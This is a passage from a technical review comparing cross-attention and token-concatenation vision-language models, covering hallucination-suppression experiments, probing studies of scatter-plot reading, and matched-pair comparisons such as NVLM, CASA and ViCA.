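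This explanation is doubtful because the cross-attention layers write to the same residual stream as the others. The state at the answer position exists after every layer, and the changes in Δ add up to its final value just as they do in LLaVA. Llama has no image positions to apply the logit lens to, but this test didn't use any.

Chance may explain part of the failure. Llama hallucinated at a rate of 15.9% in the larger experiment. At that rate, 200 questions would give about 32 false answers, or only 16 if half the questions were about objects that were present. With about 30 values in each group, the 95% interval around a d of −0.18 would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.3, which would include LLaVA's −0.65, a result that counted as a success.

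But a small sample can't explain the results for correct answers, which were far more numerous. For these, Llama's grounding layers lowered the correct answer's score on average, when they should have raised it. The hallucination layers lowered it even more, and the gap between the two sets of layers (d = 0.48) was about the same as in LLaVA (0.46).

The depth of Llama's components is a more plausible reason. The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, where the state may not yet point to "yes" or "no". An early layer can also contribute to the answer by supplying something that later layers need, without immediately changing Δ. One could test this by repeating the analysis with several hundred false answers and comparing layers at the same relative depth in Llama and the other models.

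### Does suppressing the components reduce errors?

Liu and colleagues next scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components and tested the models on 400 new questions. For Llama, they halved the outputs of all 20 components. For LLaVA, they scaled down only the ten strongest, because halving all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points.

The table shows the results, with false "yes" answers as a share of the questions about absent objects. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, assuming that half the questions were about present objects, as in POPE as a whole.

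| Model | False "yes" | Relative reduction | Accuracy | Present objects missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 52% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15% → 22% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 40% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18% → 20% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 76% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12% → 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 64% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 8% → 22% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 42% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 9% → 15% |

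Llama had the largest reduction. Halving the same number of randomly chosen components instead raised its rate of false "yes" answers by 7.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues connect Llama's result to its architecture, which they think concentrates the hallucination pathway.

But Llama's accuracy hardly changed, so if its false "yes" answers fell by 14 points, it must have missed about 14 points more of the objects that were present. It answered "no" much more often but was not noticeably better at telling whether an object was there. Llama and InternVL3-8B, the two models with the largest reductions in false "yes" answers, also had the largest increases in missed objects.

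*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) describes a similar problem with contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's word scores by comparing them with the scores it gives for an altered input. On one set of POPE questions, one such method, VCD, raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. On another set, the share rose from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. A shift towards one answer can therefore look like better vision if the model previously gave that answer too rarely.

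Errors in POPE's labels make it harder to judge the effect. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked all 500 images in the most common version of POPE. Among the adversarial questions labelled "no", the object was visible in 2.2% of cases, and another 7.3% were ambiguous. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Some of Llama's answers that were counted as hallucinations may therefore have been correct, and so may some that were counted as missed objects after the intervention.

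Liu and colleagues also applied the intervention to AMBER, a benchmark that covers objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Llama was the only model whose false answers fell substantially in all three categories, by 42%, 23% and 47%. However, Liu and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer was "no", so a model that always said "no" would have scored perfectly. The results for Qwen3-VL are better evidence of a selective effect. Its false answers about relations fell by 36% while those about attributes hardly changed, whereas a general shift towards "no" should have affected both.

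### Hallucinations in captions

A circuit found with yes-or-no questions may not explain why a model mentions an absent object in a caption. *Intervene-All-Paths* reports that hallucinations arise along several routes, including image to question, image to reply and text to text. The routes that matter depend on the format of the question and answer.

Research on captions also relies on measurements that can't be made in Llama. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, first ranked heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around the names of hallucinated objects. Llama's cross-attention heads always put all their attention on the image, so it can't drop. After further screening, they chose 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and intervened on them. As with the POPE questions, the model then reported fewer hallucinated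 objects but also fewer real ones. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%, and the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

The amount of attention may not cause the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that real and hallucinated objects get equally strong visual attention in the middle to late layers of concatenation models. They therefore applied the logit lens to the image tokens to see what the model was attending to. Llama has no such tokens to decode, so a similar study would need the patch-by-patch substitute described earlier.

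### Reading scatter plots

A model can also misread an image without inventing anything. Tartaglini and colleagues made 768 simple scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number coordinates. They asked Llama 3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B to count the points, give a point's position, calculate distances, find the highest or lowest point, and find the average position. All three models always counted one point correctly but never counted 16 correctly.

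To find which parts of the image encoder carried the answer, the researchers swapped encoder states between two plots and checked whether the answer changed to match. At the first encoder layer, swapping only the patches that contained data points always worked. In deeper layers this worked less well, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping either those patches or the rest alone. In all three models, the information had spread across the image. Because the swaps were made inside the encoder, they don't show what happens after the two designs diverge.

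Tartaglini and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal states. They trained probes for each shape's coordinates on 1,200 images and tested them on coordinate combinations left out of training.

| | Llama 3.2 11B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | InternVL3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Cross-attention | Token concatenation | Token concatenation |
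| Probe accuracy in the encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy in the language model | Rises gradually, with a jump after the first cross-attention layer | Drops sharply and doesn't recover | Stays fairly high |
| Position questions answered correctly | 63.9% | 41.9% | 91.5% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 91.7% | 88.0% | 99.2% |

The two concatenation models are at opposite extremes, with Llama between them. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the handoff from the encoder to the language model. If so, using concatenation doesn't by itself determine how well the handoff works. They note that the information in InternVL3's encoder was more localised, which may make it easier to extract. InternVL3 is also the largest of the three models and processes additional high-resolution crops of the image.

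The encoder's perfect scores are less impressive than they look. For Llama, each probe received the vectors of all 1,601 positions joined end to end, about two million numbers. Every patch has a fixed place in that list, so finding the red star there also reveals its location in the plot. The language model has to convert that location into a pair of numbers, which is harder. A lower score for the language model could mean that this conversion failed, not that the information was lost on the way.

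A low probe score also means something different in Llama, because the probes there could use only text states. Coordinates missing from the text at index 10 can still enter at index 13. A text-only probe in a concatenation model would likewise miss anything still held at the image positions.

Giving the models the correct coordinates as text tested the handoff more directly. Performance improved substantially for Llama and LLaVA-OneVision, which had made many mistakes when listing the coordinates themselves. It changed little for InternVL3, which had listed them almost perfectly. Here too, Llama behaved more like LLaVA-OneVision than InternVL3 did, even though LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 both use concatenation.

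Llama's distance calculations were an exception, since correct coordinates didn't improve them. Probes found the distance in its encoder with 100% accuracy but could hardly find it in the language model. Tartaglini and colleagues see this as another possible sign of a poor handoff. But Llama usually solved these problems by writing down the coordinates and applying the distance formula, so its states didn't need to contain the distance before it began to write. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one reply, it rounded the square root of 17 (about 4.1) to 5.

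Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised overall accuracy by 18 to 24 points, but no model scored perfectly on the test, and Tartaglini and colleagues suspect fundamental limits in current architectures. The results on position questions are evidence against this. Llama and LLaVA-OneVision started 22 points apart on these questions, but both came close to 90% after training, so both designs can learn to pass on most of the coordinates. The models also reached 98 to 99% accuracy on the training examples, so much of the remaining error comes from failing to generalise to new plots.

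## What happens when the two designs are trained alike, or one is changed into the other?

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the design, because they also differ in language model, encoder, data and training. Even cross-attention models vary widely. On the document benchmark DocVQA, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, measured a score of 55.9 for mPLUG-Owl3-8B, while Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *NVLM*, list 92.2 for Meta's model based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Several groups have therefore trained both designs with the same language model and data, or turned one design into the other. They measured how well the models answer, but no study seems to have traced how information flows through such a pair.

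### The effect of freezing the language model

Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues at Hugging Face compared the two designs while deciding how to build Idefics2. In *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), they connected the language model Mistral-7B to the image encoder SigLIP using each design and trained the versions on the same amount of data. The scores below are averages over VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA and COCO, with four worked examples in each prompt.

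| What they trained | Token concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new parts | 60.3 | 66.7 |
| The new parts, with LoRA on the language model and encoder | 69.5 | 67.3 |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights in place and trains small matrices that adjust them. Laurençon and colleagues used it because training all the weights of the concatenation model made the training diverge. With LoRA, concatenation gained 9.2 points and cross-attention only 0.6. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 12.9 points, which doesn't match its table.)

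Concatenation probably did worse with a frozen language model because it had fewer parameters to train. Only the projector and resampler were trained, and they had to produce image vectors that suited layers trained on text alone. Cross-attention adds trainable layers inside the language model. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), the cross-attention version had 2.5 billion new parameters and the concatenation version had 740 million. The frozen comparison therefore favoured cross-attention, which makes its worse result in the other comparison more informative.

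The experiment can't show whether adapting the language model or the encoder made the difference, because LoRA changed both. The concatenation model also reduced each image to 64 vectors. That raised its frozen score from 51.8 to 60.3, but it may have removed fine detail that these four benchmarks rarely test.

Dai and colleagues later found that training the language model can also help a cross-attention model a lot, at least on documents and charts. In their 72-billion-parameter version, it raised the DocVQA score from 76.4 to 82.9 and the ChartQA score from 76.2 to 82.9, while the VQAv2 score stayed at about 85. Freezing the language model is therefore a separate choice from using cross-attention, and it can lower scores on some tasks. Llama 3.2 Vision uses both cross-attention and a frozen language model, so either could explain a difference between it and LLaVA.

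### Three versions of NVLM

Dai and colleagues, at NVIDIA, built three models from the same language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with the same frozen encoder and the same collection of training data. All three divide a large image into up to six tiles and add a thumbnail, a small copy of the whole image. The encoder's output for each tile and for the thumbnail becomes 256 vectors.

NVLM-D places all these vectors in the input sequence. NVLM-X keeps them outside the sequence and has ten gated cross-attention layers, one for every eight language layers. NVLM-H is a hybrid that places the thumbnail in the sequence and feeds in the tiles through cross-attention. The final stage of training also updated the language model in all three.

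| Benchmark | NVLM-D (concatenation) | NVLM-X (cross-attention) | NVLM-H (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 853 | 828 | 831 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
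| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 65.2 | 64.6 | 66.6 |

The design made almost no difference on ordinary photographs, but concatenation scored nearly ten points higher on documents. The gap on documents was about the same in the 34-billion-parameter versions, where concatenation scored 89.1 and cross-attention scored 79.2.

Comparing NVLM-X with the hybrid, NVLM-H, helps locate the problem. Small print is legible only in the tiles, which both models pass to the text through cross-attention, and they scored almost the same on documents. Putting the thumbnail in NVLM-H's token sequence didn't help with reading, though it may have helped with MMMU and MathVista, where NVLM-H did best.

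The training differed, though. In the final stage, NVLM-D took 40,000 steps with 128 examples each and NVLM-X took 20,000 steps with 256, so both trained on about 5.1 million examples, but NVLM-D updated its weights twice as often. NVLM-H took 40,000 steps with 256 examples each, and this doubling of the data may partly explain its lead in reasoning.

Cross-attention models can also read documents well. Meta's scored 92.2, almost the same as NVLM-D, even though Meta froze the language model. Llama 3.2 Vision lets the text attend to 1,601 vectors per tile, compared with 256 in NVLM-X, and its larger version has 20 cross-attention layers to NVLM-X's ten. It was also trained on far more image-text pairs. Any of these differences could explain why it reads documents better than NVLM-X.

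Compression also makes models worse at reading text in images, and it is easy to mistake this for an effect of cross-attention. Dai and colleagues trained a small Flamingo-style model on 30,000 document samples to see whether it could memorise them. With Flamingo's resampler, which compresses the image features, the training loss stayed at around 0.4 after many passes through the data, but it fell to zero when they removed the resampler. They suspect that the resampler scrambles the spatial arrangement of the patches.

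Compressing image tokens also hurts concatenation models, mainly on documents and charts. When Böhle and colleagues compressed the image tokens of a concatenation model with a Q-Former, its average on documents and charts fell from 72.3 to 62.7 with one setting and 56.0 with another. Its average on general questions fell only from 58.6 to 57.8 and 56.9, respectively. Flamingo's compression of images into 64 summary slots could therefore make it poor at reading documents even if its cross-attention layers worked perfectly.

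### Letting text attend to text in the same layer

Böhle and colleagues' first explanation for why cross-attention does worse on fine detail was the softmax. In an ordinary cross-attention layer, the softmax forces even a word like "the" to put all its attention on the image, and the gate can't turn the layer down for that word alone. The layer may therefore add unwanted visual content to some text states and damage them.

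Their alternative, CASA (cross-attention via self-attention), also lets each word attend to itself and to the earlier text after the image. With y₁ as the first text token after the image, the layer computes

yᵢ′ = yᵢ + Attn(yᵢ ; V, y₁, …, yᵢ)

A single softmax now covers image and text, as in LLaVA. If 0.9 of the attention weight for the word "the" goes to text, 0.1 is left for the image, so the softmax works like a gate with a different value for each word. Unlike in LLaVA, the image vectors V stay the same from layer to layer.

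Böhle and colleagues trained Helium1-2B, a text-only language model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, with each kind of connection. The table gives averages from the paper's first version, released in December 2025. It includes the best of three CASA variants, and ordinary cross-attention with and without gates.

| Connection | Documents and charts | Text in images | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
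| Token concatenation | 72.3 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| CASA | 66.4 | 72.3 | 57.6 |
| Ordinary cross-attention | 30.0 and 32.0 | 31.1 and 32.2 | 59.8 and 60.4 |

On these figures, letting text attend to text reduced the gap on documents and charts from about 40 points to six. But the ordinary cross-attention models scored so low on these tasks that something else may have gone wrong in their training. NVLM-X, which also uses ordinary cross-attention, scored 82.9 on both DocVQA and ChartQA.

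The revised version of the paper reverses the claim. In its comparison, ordinary cross-attention averages 68.1 and concatenation 69.8, and adding text to the cross-attention layers barely changes the average. The appendix gives scores for individual benchmarks, with images of up to 952 by 952 pixels:

| Connection | ChartQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA | TextVQA | AI2D | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
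| Token concatenation | 80.0 | 87.2 | 55.3 | 74.4 | 64.6 | 54.0 |
| Cross-attention | 75.9 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 73.8 | 66.2 | 54.3 |

The caption suggests that this cross-attention model may be the one with text in its cross-attention layers, but according to the revised paper, that makes little difference. Cross-attention still trails by about four points on both charts and infographics (InfoVQA) and by less than two on documents, but does slightly better on science diagrams (AI2D). The gap on documents is much smaller than in NVLM, which makes it less likely that the design accounts for all of NVLM's gap.

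The first version of the paper also reported an experiment that seemed to support the softmax explanation. Böhle and colleagues stopped each text token in a trained CASA model from attending to itself in the CASA layers. The model's DocVQA score fell from 88.9 to 72.5 and its AI2D score from 75.1 to 37.7. The model had learned during training to rely on tokens attending to themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model trained without this would do badly.

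Ordinary cross-attention may have its own way of keeping a word's state nearly unchanged. If the word attends mainly to image patches with small value vectors, the layer adds little to its state, even though the attention weights still sum to 1. Böhle and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why a trained model can manage without text in these layers.

### Keeping the image tokens fixed

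Cross-attention also lacks processing at the image positions. In *ViCA*, Liu and colleagues removed this processing from LLaVA-1.5. The projected image vectors skipped all of the language model's attention updates and feed-forward networks, so the text had access to the same 576 vectors at layer 30 as at layer 0. In a second version, they also limited that access to a few layers.

Both versions were retrained with LLaVA's data and two-stage procedure, using language models of three sizes. The percentages compare each model's average score on nine benchmarks with the normal LLaVA's.

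| Size | Image tokens fixed | Also limited to a few layers | Layers with access to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100.3% | 98.7% | 0, 1, 14, 15, 18, 19, 21–23 (of 32) |
| 7B | 98.8% | 97.8% | 0, 1, 7–11, 14 (of 32) |
| 13B | 97.4% | 97.0% | 0, 6, 8–10, 13, 14, 16 (of 40) |

The 3B model's average rose only because of one benchmark, the Chinese version of MMBench, on which its score went from 28.6 to 34.9. Without that benchmark, the average is 97.6% of normal, in line with the larger models. Liu and colleagues say limiting access lowers performance by 1 to 3%, but that figure compares the final model with the normal LLaVA. Compared with the version whose image tokens were already fixed, limiting access lowered it by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

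Liu and colleagues chose the layers by measuring the cosine similarity between each text state before and after it received information from the image. A low similarity means that the image changed the state a lot. In the 7B model, this gave the eight layers in the table. A large change may not affect the answer, so they checked the choice by blocking access to the image in the other layers, as described in an earlier section. They then retrained the 7B model with access in only the eight chosen layers and normal processing at the image positions. It reached 99.5% of the normal average, and 100.5% when they also opened layer 16. A gain from restricting the model is probably chance, which suggests that differences of about 1% between these runs mean little.

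The chosen layers also support the view that the language model sets the depth of fusion. The 3B and 7B models have the same design, training data and number of layers (32), but apart from layers 0 and 1, the chosen layers lie between 14 and 23 in the 3B model and between 7 and 14 in the 7B model. The method limits this support, because the 3B model kept only 87.1% of its average when access was restricted to the chosen layers without retraining.

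### What the image positions do

Once trained, LLaVA needs the processing at its image positions. When Liu and colleagues switched off the attention updates there in the 7B model without retraining it, its average score fell to 91.7% of normal. Switching off the feed-forward networks there instead lowered it to 71.2%. With retraining, the scores were 100.2% and 99.2% of normal, respectively.

The feed-forward networks may matter more in the finished model because the image encoder has already mixed the patches, so further attention among them adds little. The vectors must still be converted into a form that the later layers can use. LLaVA's training procedure trains the projector and the language model but keeps the encoder frozen, so the retrained model must either convert the vectors in the projector or learn to use them unconverted when text attends to them.

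This affects how to interpret experiments on finished concatenation models. Palacios and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision depends on early processing at its image positions. That shows how the trained model works, but a model trained without such processing might do nearly as well. Similarly, the logit lens finds object names at image positions in later layers, but a model may not need them there. In the retrained LLaVA, the vectors at image positions never change, so such names cannot form there gradually, yet the model still answers most questions correctly.

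Performance drops more on tasks that depend on detail. The 7B model with both changes kept 94.3% of its normal average on eight benchmarks that rely heavily on vision, but only 74.8% on tests that require drawing a box around a described object. On one of these, RefCOCO's first test set, the share of boxes that overlapped sufficiently with the correct one fell from 63.1% to 40.9%. A looser measure based only on the centre of the box fell from 92.0% to 81.5%. The model often still found the object but placed the edges of the box badly.

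Placing the edges may require comparing neighbouring patches, which the image positions of the normal LLaVA can do. The model may also need to attend to the image in late layers as it writes the coordinates, and the changed version can't. Liu and colleagues tested only the version with both changes on these tasks, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Testing the version with fixed image tokens and image access in every layer would separate them.

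Böhle and colleagues provide some evidence that the processing itself helps with detail. They took a CASA model, whose image vectors are normally fixed, and passed the vectors through the language model's feed-forward networks. The average score rose from 55.7 to 58.1 on documents and charts and from 64.1 to 66.6 on text in images, but fell from 44.1 to 43.2 on general questions. The experiment was small, and the encoder was frozen. A trainable encoder might learn to do some of the same processing before the image reaches the language model.

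ViCA is still closer to LLaVA than Llama 3.2 Vision is. Its text tokens attend to image and text tokens through one softmax, using the language model's own matrices, and it has no added cross-attention layers. The experiment shows that a concatenation model can do without most of the processing at its image positions, but not whether replacing the shared attention with separate layers is equally harmless. Böhle and colleagues' comparison addresses that question.

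### Converting a finished model

Böhle and colleagues also turned a finished concatenation model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, into a CASA model. They removed the image tokens from the sequence, added CASA layers beside the existing self-attention layers, and trained only the new layers and the last four blocks of the image encoder. The rest of the model stayed frozen. The first version of the paper gives these scores:

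| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| DocVQA | 91.5 | 88.9 |
| TextVQA | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| GQA | 61.0 | 59.4 |
| AI2D | 80.1 | 75.1 |
| InfoVQA | 71.6 | 59.6 |

The frozen language layers kept working when visual information came from added layers instead of image tokens in the sequence. This suggests that what they do with visual information in the text states doesn't depend much on how it got there. But each added layer began as a copy of one of Qwen's self-attention layers, which had already learned to attend to images, so the added layers didn't have to learn this from scratch.

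Infographics were the main exception. In the revised version of the paper, the loss on InfoVQA is even larger, from 75.1 to 57.4. Infographics often spread related facts over a large picture, so processing at the image positions might help by combining information from distant parts before the text attends to it. Böhle and colleagues did not test that explanation, and it fits poorly with their comparison of models trained alike, where cross-attention was only 3.5 points behind on InfoVQA. The frozen language model may account for more of the loss, since it had learned to answer such questions with image tokens in every layer and could not adapt to losing them.

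Some newer designs keep processing at the image positions only where it seems most useful. *VISion On Request* describes a model that gets the general content of a picture through cross-attention and uses a few selected self-attention layers to refine the image vectors when a task requires detail. *Layer-wise Vision Injection with Disentangled Attention for Efficient LVLMs* (2025) describes a model that removes more of this processing by passing only the text through the language model's layers and using the image features only when text and image interact. NVLM-H divides the work by resolution, with a small overview in the sequence and the detailed tiles outside it, while *VISion On Request* divides it by layer. Because ViCA does worse on boxes and fine detail, dividing the work by layer looks more promising, since the detailed image vectors can then go through the layers that refine them.

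### Tracing a matched pair

A model seems able to answer general questions about photographs without updating the image tokens from layer to layer or having access to the image in every layer. The revised version of *CASA* suggests that it also doesn't need text in the same attention layer as the image. Updating the image tokens appears to help most with fine detail and exact location. Adapting the language model to images helps in both designs, although the models that researchers usually compare make this benefit look specific to concatenation.

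These conclusions are about accuracy, and two models can give the same answers even if one sends visual information directly to the answer position and the other sends it through the question tokens. Nobody appears to have published knockout or patching experiments on two models that differ only in design.

The LLaVA models in *ViCA* would be a good place to start testing whether LLaVA's two stages of fusion depend on changes at the image positions. The normal version and the one with fixed image tokens share their language model, encoder and training data, and the text in both can attend to the image in all 32 layers. If blocking that attention had its two largest effects at the same depths in both models, the two stages could not depend on those changes. If the later stage disappeared in the version with fixed image tokens, it would probably depend on the image positions changing before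 the text attends to them.

Because a model may use another route when one is knocked out, experimenters would also need to patch between pairs of images, as Salazar and colleagues did with Qwen3-VL. In the version with fixed image tokens, they could also test a single layer's access to the image in isolation, as in a cross-attention model.

To test the effect of separate cross-attention layers, researchers would need a pair of models like Böhle and colleagues' Helium models. Both versions start from the same language model and encoder, and both train the language model, which removes the biggest confound in comparisons between LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. They would still differ in size, because cross-attention adds about 350 million parameters. Researchers could start by combining question tokens from one picture with image features from another and measuring how often the answer follows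 the question tokens.
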